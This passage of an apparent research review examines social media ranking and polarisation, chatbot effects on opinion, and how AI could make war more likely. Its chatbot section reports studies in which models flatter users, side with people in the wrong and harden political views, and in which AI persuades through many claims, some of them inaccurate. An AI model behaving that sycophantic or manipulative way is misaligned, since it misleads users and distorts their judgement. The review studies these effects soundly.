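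Parties told Facebook much the same. In April 2019 two of its researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 per cent negative, and attributed the shift to the new ranking. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks, but "you use what works". Stars and Stripes (2021), in a Washington Post report from Warsaw, describes complaints from mainstream parties in several countries about a "structural incentive to engage in attack politics". A party that stopped attacking while its rivals continued would lose attention to them.

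Facebook denied causing these divisions. A spokesperson told Fox Business that the change was meant to prioritise posts that inspire conversations between family and friends (*Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*). Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people would exploit any ranking system and that a Facebook team worked to limit the damage. Zuckerberg said it was illogical to accuse the company of pushing anger for profit, because advertisers don't want their ads beside angry posts.

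The company's good intentions and the parties' complaints could both be genuine, since Facebook could want friendly conversation, reward comments because they usually indicate it, and end up rewarding quarrels. Zuckerberg's response to a later staff proposal is harder to reconcile with his defence. According to an internal memo from April 2020, when staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, he was open to a test but not to a launch that would materially reduce meaningful social interactions. Facebook did remove the boost for civic and health information that spring, and by 1 October 2020 it had also cut the weight of an angry emoji from five to zero.

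The outside evidence from Poland supports only part of the parties' account. Dominik Batorski, whose firm Sotrender analyses social media, found that negative posts seemed to do better after 2018, which fits the claim that the rewards changed. But Civic Platform, one of the two biggest parties, seems to have turned more negative in 2015, the year it lost elections, and the main page of its rival, Law and Justice, became more positive after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the political fighting happened elsewhere. None of this measures whether Polish voters came to dislike one another more.

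### Switching the ranking off

During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on a large set of experiments. In one, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological feeds, which show the newest posts first. They measured affective polarisation between two weeks and three months after the start and found no significant effect, even though people saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less.

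In another experiment, researchers showed people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics and again found no evidence of an effect on polarisation. In a companion paper, Guess and colleagues reported that reshared posts increased the spread of political news but did not detectably change beliefs or opinions.

These results count against the simple theory that the ranking keeps users hostile and that they calm down once it stops. The study doesn't test what the Polish parties described. As Milli and colleagues point out, it leaves out any effect of the ranking on what people post, which would reach both groups.

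### What the ranking selects

Milli and colleagues examined which tweets Twitter's ranking showed people. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. They said whether each political tweet expressed animosity and whether it made them feel better or worse about the other side.

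The ranked tweets expressed 0.24 standard deviations more animosity towards the reader's political opponents than the chronological ones did, and left readers feeling 0.17 standard deviations worse about those opponents. Among political tweets, the biggest difference was in how angry the writers seemed, at 0.75 standard deviations.

Milli and colleagues tested whether readers simply like angry tweets by asking them whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. Twitter had found in its own tests that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. So the ranking succeeded at holding people's attention while showing them political tweets they wanted less than those in the chronological feed.

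This is good evidence about selection but weaker evidence about polarisation. Users answered straight after reading each tweet, so the study didn't measure whether their feelings lasted. They were also younger than Twitter users generally and more likely to be Democrats. But the comparison could understate the ranking's influence. If years of ranking had already encouraged people to write angrier tweets, or led users to follow angrier accounts, the chronological tweets would have been angrier too.

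### Moving hostile posts

To find out whether hostile posts change people's feelings for longer than a moment, researchers have to control how many of those posts people see. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, controlled this exposure without X's help. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their X feed before they saw it. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile.

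The study took place in the summer of 2024, before the American presidential election, and 1,256 people completed it. They used their usual feeds for three days, then began a week of treatment. Each experiment compared an altered feed with an unchanged one. The first, with 727 people, pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and the second, with 529, added extra hostile posts. The extra posts came from other participants' feeds and matched the reader's politics.

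The day after treatment ended, participants rated the opposing party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with their control groups, people who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Short surveys inside the feed gave similar results. Most participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

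Piccardi and colleagues say these effects are equal in size to about three years of change in American affective polarisation, but nobody knows how long the warmer feelings lasted. The surveys inside the feed also detected changes in anger and sadness, which had gone by the final survey.

The true effects may also be smaller than estimated. Judging by the width of the intervals, the two experiments could reliably detect only effects of at least about 2.8 and 3.3 degrees. Significant estimates from studies of that size tend to be too high, because an estimate is more likely to reach significance when chance has inflated it. Still, feelings moved in the expected direction in both experiments, which makes a fluke less likely.

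The researchers found no significant change in how long people spent on X or how often they reposted, and they suggest that a company could demote hostile posts without losing much engagement. That would weaken the excuse that competition prevents companies from demoting them, but the evidence is thin. People who saw extra hostile posts reposted 1.07 per cent of the time, against 0.52 per cent in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, but a company would want a much larger test before concluding that there was no effect.

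Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts did not get more than moderate ones. An engagement-based feed might therefore spread hostility mainly by promoting political posts in general.

### Switching the ranking on

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the feed X actually ran, whereas Piccardi and colleagues tested one of their own design. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people. About a quarter of those recruited had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could test switching the ranking on as well as off.

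Neither switching the ranking on (−0.004 standard deviations) nor switching it off (0.002) had a significant effect on a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation. Based on a back-calculation from the published significance level, switching it on probably did not change the measure by more than about 0.04 standard deviations in either direction.

Political opinions changed only among people who switched the ranking on. Their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The ranked feed contained more posts from political activists and conservatives than the chronological feed, and 58 per cent fewer from news organisations.

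People who switched the ranking on also began following more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues think this explains why switching it off had no effect, since users who leave the ranked feed still follow the accounts they found through it. They acknowledge it is also possible that people who had chosen the chronological feed differ from everybody else in ways the survey missed, such as wanting more control, and react differently to the same posts.

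The shift seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents and hardly at all among Democrats, though the sample was too small to be sure. If so, X's feed may have widened disagreement between the parties without making their supporters dislike each other more. An assessor who measured only affective polarisation would have missed such a change.

### Why the results conflict

| Experiment | What researchers compared | When people answered | Feelings about political opponents |
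|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranked and chronological feeds | Two weeks to three months after the start | No detectable effect |
| Milli and colleagues, February 2023 | Tweets from ranked and chronological feeds | After each tweet | 0.17 standard deviations worse after ranked tweets |
| Gauthier and colleagues, summer 2023 | Ranked and chronological feeds | After about seven weeks | No detectable effect on a combined measure |
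| Piccardi and colleagues, summer 2024 | Fewer or more hostile posts against the usual feed | The day after a week of treatment | 2.11 degrees warmer with fewer, 2.48 colder with more |

Some of the conflict comes from what researchers measured and when. A reader may feel worse about the other party just after reading an insulting tweet but feel as usual by the evening. Affective polarisation may also change too slowly for a study of a few weeks to detect. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that opinions about current issues can shift faster than deeper political identities. Gauthier and colleagues combined affective polarisation with partisanship, which may have made any change in feelings harder to see.

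The size of the change in people's feeds could matter too. Piccardi and colleagues removed about 91 per cent of hostile posts. If switching from a ranked to a chronological feed removes only 20 per cent, and the effect shrinks in proportion, the effect would be about 0.46 degrees. That is less than 0.02 standard deviations if ratings vary as in the earlier example. Gauthier and colleagues could easily have missed an effect that small, so the two studies' results would be consistent.

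But the same calculation doesn't work for the people who saw more hostile posts. Their exposure rose by only 23 per cent, yet their feelings cooled by 2.48 degrees. At that rate, a 20 per cent change would move feelings by about 0.09 standard deviations, which Gauthier and colleagues probably would have detected. Perhaps attacks from a reader's own side have a stronger effect than the average hostile post, or perhaps one of the estimates is quite inaccurate.

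A popular explanation for the 2020 results is that users' networks were already settled. Most Facebook users had spent years with a ranked feed, and a few months without it would not undo their choices of whom to follow. This could explain why their political opinions didn't change. It is a less convincing reason for the lack of change in affective polarisation, because Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on that when they switched the ranking on.

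The platform can also change before or during a study. By the month before the 2020 election, Facebook had removed the reshare boost for civic posts and stopped rewarding angry emojis, so the experiments around that election could not test the rule that political parties had complained about in 2019. Bagchi and colleagues objected that Facebook also changed its ordinary feed during the study, and the study's researchers replied in print. Such a change still allows a fair comparison between the two feeds for those months, but makes it risky to apply the result to other years.

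### Whether polarisation came first

Sceptics have a broader argument, which Facebook has used to defend itself. The company says that some partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before social networks existed. It also says that polarisation isn't rising everywhere Facebook is popular, as it would be if Facebook were the chief cause. The argument could still be right even though Facebook has an obvious interest in making it.

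The argument works well against the claim that feeds are the main cause of polarisation. Polarisation that began before the News Feed must have had other causes, and countries with the same app but different trends must differ in some other way. In Poland, for example, the 2015 migrant crisis and a bitter contest between two parties came before the 2018 ranking change.

Comparing trends across countries works less well against the smaller claim that a feed could add to a division that was already growing, or do so only where parties stand to gain from attacking each other. To rule that out, a sceptic would have to know what would have happened in each country without the feed. Whether division rose or fell in a country does not show whether the feed added to it.

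Other research suggests that users' own choices matter more than many critics assumed. Studies found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube videos through subscriptions or links from other sites. Milli and colleagues note that a popular earlier theory held that YouTube's recommendations led people to such videos step by step. Gauthier and colleagues report that studies of Google's search engine and of YouTube found little evidence that these services confine people to views they already hold.

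There is also evidence that using a social network can polarise people even if the ranking isn't the cause. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. Deactivation removes the ranking, but it also removes friends' posts, group discussions and the time spent reading them, so the result doesn't show which of these mattered.

### Judging a particular rule

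"Do algorithms polarise?" is too broad a question to test. A chronological feed also follows an algorithm, which ranks posts only by time. An assessor can reach a useful conclusion only by comparing one ranking rule with another, on a named platform, over a stated period and for a stated outcome.

The easiest test is to run both ranking rules on the same pool of posts and count the hostile ones near the top. If the counts hardly differ, the choice of rule probably has little direct effect through hostile posts. If they differ a lot, it is worth assigning people to each rule and asking about their feelings weeks later. Neither test covers how parties and publishers respond. To measure that, the assessor has to compare what they post before and after the change, preferably using similar countries that the change reached later as a comparison.

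The replacement rule needs testing as well. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed that gave priority to the tweets users said they wanted. It contained less hostility than the ranked feed, but mainly because it showed fewer tweets from political opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the ranked feed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without displacing opponents' tweets.

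There is fairly strong evidence that Facebook's 2018 rule gave parties an incentive to attack. Company researchers and parties in several countries thought it did, and the Polish data partly support this. The evidence about voters is weak, and it is not known how much the rule increased hostility among them.

X's 2023 ranking selected more hostile tweets than a chronological feed, at least in February. Switching the ranking on that summer changed some users' political opinions but had no detectable effect on affective polarisation over seven weeks. In the 2024 experiment, a feed with fewer hostile posts made people slightly warmer towards their opponents, at least for a day or so.

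These findings may not apply to X's present feed. For years outsiders could rarely tell what had changed. An earlier release of some of X's code appeared to leave out the ranking weights, according to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. Publishing the weights helps outsiders track changes, but the weights soon change again. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, a user who follows the releases, reports that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" rose from 43.2 points in August 2026 to 47.52 by late September. An assessor should therefore record the version of the ranking rule as well as the date, and repeat at least the count of hostile posts when the weights change.

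## Testing how chatbots change opinion and public debate

A social media feed selects from posts that people have already written, so researchers can rank the same posts in two ways and compare the results. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, usually in private. It could change public opinion in three ways while being helpful and following its developer's policies. It may agree with each user and so strengthen the views they already hold. If millions of people consult similar models, their views may become more alike. Chatbots may also lower the cost of persuasion so much that parties, lobbyists and governments start doing things they couldn't afford before.

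### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong every time, but on average the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of cases. Companies have since replaced some of these models, including GPT-4o, so today's rate may be different.

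The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot, which either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, people who got the endorsement rated themselves 1.03 points higher on being in the right and 0.49 points lower on willingness to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two further experiments, where 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50 per cent after an endorsement. In one experiment, some participants were told that a human had written the reply. They trusted it more, but it influenced their judgement about as much as a reply labelled as AI.

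These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so the gap could come from praise making people stubborn, criticism making them sorry, or both. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, where 1,099 people discussed conflicts with a sycophantic or an impartial chatbot. After one conversation, the sycophantic group was no more inclined to blame the other person and no worse at seeing their side. The two studies asked different questions, so they don't contradict each other, but criticism may account for a good part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found. Cheng and colleagues would reply that people often took their neutral answers as quiet approval, in which case a neutral comparison understates the effect of agreement.

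The evidence on politics is more direct. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans held a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated their views, some with one that questioned those views, and some with one that had no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The later experiments added newer models and the topics of abortion, immigration and healthcare.

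Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones made them less so. The third experiment separated the effect of the facts a chatbot offered from the effect of its validation. The facts, which all supported the user's side, caused most of the change in attitudes, while the validation mainly made the conversation enjoyable. An assessor who searched transcripts for compliments would therefore miss the main cause of the change. A list of accurate statistics that all favour gun control contains no flattery, but it could still harden the views of someone who already supports it.

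Sycophancy can also be a side effect of a design choice that looks harmless. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), researchers trained five models to sound friendlier. The friendlier models were more likely to go along with false beliefs, such as the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack.

### Many people, similar models

An assessor can't find a narrowing of views by reading one conversation, because it is a property of a collection. Suppose four residents comment on night flights at their airport, first on their own and then with an AI assistant. They make these arguments:

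| Resident | Alone | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A | Sleep, jobs | Sleep, air quality, jobs |
| B | Sleep, air quality | Sleep, air quality, jobs |
| C | Wildlife, house prices | Sleep, air quality, house prices |
| D | Schools, jobs | Sleep, air quality, house prices |

One simple measure scores the similarity of two comments by dividing the number of arguments they share by the number of different arguments in the two together. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity across all pairs. Without the assistant, A and B share one argument out of three, as do A and D, so each pair has a similarity of 0.33. The other four pairs share nothing, so the average similarity is 0.11 and diversity is 0.89. With the assistant, two pairs are identical and the other four share two arguments out of four. The average similarity rises to 0.67 and diversity falls to 0.33.

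Each resident now makes three arguments instead of two, so a reviewer who marked the comments one at a time would probably say the assistant had improved them all. But nobody mentions wildlife or schools any more. The diversity score would also have fallen, to 0.50, if all four residents had mentioned sleep and air quality and each had added one argument of their own, even though no argument would have disappeared. It therefore helps to count the distinct arguments as well.

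Researchers usually compare whole texts, using software that converts each one into a list of numbers and calculates how close any two lists are. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers of very short stories ideas from a language model. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative and better written than those by unaided writers, but the stories also resembled one another more.

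*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) compared argumentative essays that people wrote alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained on human feedback. Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. This fits Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' suggestion that training a model to please raters narrows what it expresses. However, the added similarity came from the model's sentences, and the sentences people wrote themselves were no less varied.

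That leaves some doubt about whether opinions narrow along with the writing. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) gives some reason to think they can. Participants wrote a post about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards. If most of a country used an assistant with the same slant, even an unintended one, opinion could drift in one direction.

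All three studies used models that are now old, and none followed a real public debate. Switching between chatbots may not add much variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) found that models from different companies often give very similar answers to open-ended questions.

A sycophantic chatbot can also make users' arguments more alike. Two neighbours who disagree about night flights might each become more certain of their view while taking their arguments from the same short list. Researchers who asked only whether they were for or against the flights would find no change.

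### AI against professional persuaders

People pay for persuasion, and a chatbot that persuades well for a lawful campaign is working as intended. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI system and rated it again.

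Ordinary online workers moved opinion 4.7 points more than a non-political chat did. The difference was 7.2 points for the best performers from a persuasion tournament and 8.3 points for elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had picked their own issues and researched them for about eight hours. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm did no better than the debaters.

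The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. But when the researchers slowed the AI to the debaters' pace and limited it to messages of about the same length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The debaters had been writing about 54 words in 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down.

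Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with a change of opinion, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

Tests of single messages would miss the persuasive advantage chatbots gain by making many claims quickly over a conversation, and customers want that speed. The number of claims in a whole conversation would be a better early sign of persuasive power than manipulative language.

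AI also raised more money than human canvassers in the fourth experiment, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Participants who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than those who chatted about something else. Those who talked to a canvasser whose firm used to raise money for the charity gave 7 pence more.

Most of the effect on opinion wore off. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. This may not matter to a campaign that ends on polling day. The policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, which would cost about £33 at the £140 an hour the researchers paid canvassers. A chatbot costs far less and can hold thousands of conversations at once. But participants had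 agreed to take part in a paid study, and few voters would give a party's chatbot 14 minutes, so finding willing listeners may now be the expensive part of persuasion.

### When division pays

Experiments on voters can't show what politicians will do once persuasion is cheap. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) used a mathematical model to study this question and did not examine any real government, campaign or chatbot.

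The simplest version has one ruling group, which he calls an elite, and a public divided over two policies. The elite can adopt a policy only if at least half the public supports it. Circumstances change at random, and the elite's preferred policy changes with them. The elite can pay to shift public support, but large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones. The elite may be selfish or may want what is best for everyone.

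An invented example shows why a government can benefit from a divided public. Suppose that a government gains 100 from getting the right policy and loses *x*²/4 from moving public support by *x* percentage points. Support for night flights is 60 per cent. The government wants the flights this year, but there is an even chance that it will want to ban them next year.

- If it leaves opinion alone, a ban would mean moving support down by 10 points, at a cost of 25. Since there is a one in two chance of needing to do this, the expected cost is 12.5.
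- If it spends 6.25 now to bring support down to 55 per cent, it still gets its flights. A ban next year would then cost another 6.25, or 3.1 on average, and the expected total is about 9.4.

So the government spends resources to shrink its own majority. An evenly divided public gives it a kind of insurance, because a small shift in opinion either way is enough to change the result. Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this model either leaves opinion unchanged or moves it closer to an even split.

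Cheaper persuasion strengthens this pull. At the original price, moving opinion by 20 points costs 100, which is the most the government would pay. If AI cuts the price to a quarter, the government would pay to move opinion by up to 40 points. It would then interfere with majorities that used to be too large to be worth shifting, and opinion would approach an even split sooner.

Rivalry can reverse the result and give elites a reason to build agreement. Kunievsky adds a second elite that always wants the opposite policy, and the two take turns in power. A public split 55 to 45 is now risky for the first elite, because the rival can overturn the majority next year by spending 6.25. The first elite may prefer to build support up to 70 per cent, which Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock", because the rival would then have to spend 100 to gain 100 and so has no reason to try.

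A semi-lock is possible only while persuasion costs enough to deter the rival. If the cost falls to a quarter, the majority needed to deter the rival in the example rises from 70 to 90 per cent. The public would then become more united if the first elite was willing to pay for that larger majority. If the cost falls below *x*²/25, even unanimous support isn't enough. When Kunievsky simulated many turns in power, low costs led both elites to push opinion towards an even split, because neither could stop the other from reversing its changes.

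Real politics probably does not work like this. In the model, public opinion stays where the last elite left it until somebody pays to move it again, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of a conversation's effect disappeared within months. If opinion drifts back by itself, a government that pays this year to make next year's change easier may be wasting its money. Only the elite in power can persuade people in the model, whereas real oppositions campaign constantly and can buy the same AI. Kunievsky also uses "polarisation" to mean an even split on a policy, not affective polarisation.

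The model predicts that a secure government will sometimes spend money to lose supporters, and researchers could check this. Such behavior would be surprising, and anyone who found an apparent case would first have to rule out ordinary incompetence. It is more plausible that political actors simply change their behavior when persuasion becomes cheaper. Researchers could look for such changes in campaign spending, in the number of conversations campaigns hold with voters, and in how often governments try to shift opinion on issues they used to regard as settled.

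### Conversations that reduced division

Persuasive chatbots can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited more than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo responded to that evidence over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and had not recovered two months later. This is impressive because many psychologists had thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and that facts could not change them. Rathje and colleagues' disagreeable chatbots also made people's attitudes less extreme.

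AI can help groups as well. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a system that mediates between people who disagree. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted statements that the whole group might accept, the members criticised the leading draft, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and afterwards tended to be less divided. The researchers got similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

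These results rule out the claim that chatbots inevitably divide people. They don't show what chatbots do in ordinary use, because the researchers had instructed their systems to debunk or mediate, and participants had agreed to talk to them. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people consistently preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. AI can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories, according to research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

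The mediation study also complicates any test for sameness, because a group that finds common ground will usually score lower on diversity than it did before, as the residents with their assistant did. To tell a good agreement from a loss of ideas, an assessor has to check what happened to the minority's arguments. Tessler and colleagues did this and found that successful statements respected the majority view but also included dissenting voices. In the airport example, the argument about wildlife dropped out without anyone addressing it.

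### What even-handedness tests measure

Developers test chatbots for political bias. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test that uses pairs of prompts approaching one topic from opposite sides, such as requests to argue for and against a policy. A grading model checks whether the chatbot responds to both prompts equally thoroughly and willingly, whether it acknowledges opposing views, and whether it refuses to answer. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test for similar asymmetries, and for answers in which the chatbot presents political opinions as its own or amplifies the user's slant.

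Hackenburg and colleagues raise a real concern that companies could tilt public debate by choosing which positions their models will argue for. Comparing paired answers is a good way to detect this.

But a chatbot can treat both sides equally and still cause any of these harms. One that tells both supporters and opponents of gun control that they are right may harden the views of both. If a chatbot gives everybody the same balanced summary, a million people may then repeat the same four arguments. A chatbot that writes equally strong appeals for each party makes persuasion cheaper for both, which is the change that Kunievsky's model depends on. OpenAI's check for escalation should catch some cases where a chatbot agrees too readily with its user, at least when the prompt is openly slanted, but it won't show whether anybody's opinion changed.

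A company that tries to reduce a chatbot's bias by asking users how biased it seems might end up making it more sycophantic. Rathje and colleagues found that people regarded sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often called sycophantic models "objective" or "fair".

An assessor can extend the paired tests with fairly little extra work. To test whether a model tends to agree with the user, the assessor would ask the same factual question as a supporter of a position and then as an opponent, and count how many of the facts in each answer favour the user's side. To test whether its answers are too similar, the assessor would collect answers to a thousand differently worded questions and count the distinct arguments. These tests would identify models that deserve an experiment with people, but they would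 not measure an effect on society.

### What longer studies add

Most of this evidence comes from single conversations, while real users return for months. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Every other day, participants discussed a personal matter with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a control group used no chatbot.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot did not become significantly more certain of their views or less intellectually humble than people who used the neutral one, and they spent as much time with others. But they felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, and became almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group. The researchers had listed satisfaction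 as an exploratory measure, so another team should try to repeat that result.

A single conversation could not have revealed this change. Friends who disagree with a user can undo some of the harm a sycophantic chatbot does, but only if the user still asks what they think. If the user gradually stops asking, the chatbot's influence could grow even though each conversation has no more effect than the last. Three weeks may be too short to see that happen. Unlike many commercial products, the chatbots also kept no memory of earlier conversations, so a chatbot with a memory might have a stronger effect.

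A study of political opinion could use the same four groups and run for six months or more. It would show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or fade, as the effects of single conversations did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, and whether people given a challenging chatbot keep using it. Each month, the researchers could ask participants to explain a political view in their own words, without AI, and count the different arguments each group gives. If that number fell among chatbot users but not in the control group, that would be evidence that people's own thinking had narrowed, not only the text that models write for them.

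Even then, people in the control group would hear arguments from other chatbot users. Assigning whole colleges or workplaces to each chatbot would capture some of that spillover. It would also let researchers test whether people who have used the same chatbot for months disagree with each other less.

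## Assessing whether a system makes conflict more likely

Researchers can't assign different weapons to governments and count the wars that follow, as they can assign different chatbots to workplaces. Wars between states are also too rare for the statistical methods used to study voters. Suppose a new weapon doubles the yearly chance of war between two rivals from 1 to 2 per cent. Their chance of staying at peace for the next ten years falls only from about 90 to 82 per cent, so an assessor would learn almost nothing about the weapon from a peaceful decade. The assessor therefore has to start from an explanation of why states fight, identify which of the causes the system affects, and look for that effect in peacetime.

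### Why a cheaper deal can fail

War is expensive, so two sides could usually both do better by agreeing in advance on roughly the division that a war would produce. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (James Fearon, 1995) examines why they sometimes fight anyway.

One of his explanations is that neither side can trust the other to keep the agreement. He compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back without risk, so without a sheriff neither can believe the other's promise not to.

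In his model, two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a province. A wins with probability *p* if it attacks first, and with a lower probability *q* if B does. The first-strike advantage, *p* − *q*, is how much either side raises its chance of winning by attacking first instead of being attacked. War does A harm worth *c* and B harm worth *k*, measured on the same scale as the prize.

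- By attacking first, A can expect *p* − *c*, so it keeps the peace only if a settlement gives it at least that much.
- By attacking first, B can expect 1 − *q* − *k*, so it keeps the peace only if A's share is no more than *q* + *k*.

The bargaining range is the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Here it runs from *p* − *c* to *q* + *k*, and it exists only if

*p* − *q* ≤ *c* + *k*

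In other words, the advantage of striking first must not exceed the combined cost of the war.

### Better sensors and cheaper weapons

AI could close the bargaining range by changing either side of this inequality. In the illustrative figures below, better sensors help whichever state attacks first to find and destroy the other's forces. Separately, uncrewed weapons reduce what both states would lose by fighting.

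| Situation | *p* | *q* | Cost to each side | Least that A will accept | Most that B will let A have |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Better sensors | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Uncrewed weapons | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Before AI, any split that gives A between 45 and 55 per cent keeps the peace. With better sensors, A wants at least 55 per cent and B will allow A at most 45, so every split gives at least one side a reason to attack. Uncrewed weapons also leave no peaceful split, though the gap between the two demands is smaller. Both systems work perfectly, and these results don't depend on either government becoming greedier.

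A system that simply makes one side stronger does not have this effect. If only A buys the sensors and they help it equally in attack and defence, *p* might rise to 0.65 and *q* to 0.55. The range then runs from 0.55 to 0.65, as wide as before. A can demand more, but peaceful settlements still exist. An assessor therefore needs to know how much more a system helps a state that moves first than one that moves second, which cannot be read from the system's accuracy.

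Cheap weapons alone can't close the range either. They closed it in the table because the first-strike advantage was already 0.10. If *p* and *q* were equal, some settlement would exist as long as war had any cost.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often eliminate the range of possible settlements. In July 1914 European leaders apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same military technology until then. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range and so make other causes of war more dangerous, such as bluffing or a dispute over something hard to divide. An assessor should therefore report a narrower range as a risk, even if some settlements remain.

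### Missiles that can no longer hide

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb an attack and still retaliate. States protect it by hiding missiles in submarines or moving them on trucks. As long as enough missiles would survive, a state gains very little by attacking first.

AI could weaken this protection by combining data from many sensors to track the missiles. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that even a state that wanted only to defend itself might then feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, and that any fighting that resulted might not involve AI. They add that it remains to be seen how plausible this is.

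Some arithmetic supports their caution. If a country has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 50 is only about 8 per cent. At 99 per cent, it is about 61 per cent. These figures assume that the attacker's misses are independent, and could be far too low if, for example, breaking one communications network revealed every launcher at once.

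But a government may become alarmed long before a rival can find all its nuclear forces. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts convened by RAND, an American research organisation, warned that faster analysis of intelligence could convince countries that their nuclear forces were increasingly vulnerable and lead them to take more drastic steps. Governments act on what they believe *p* and *q* to be. A tracking system that barely works could therefore frighten a rival, and an excellent one might not affect the rival's decisions until the rival learned of it.

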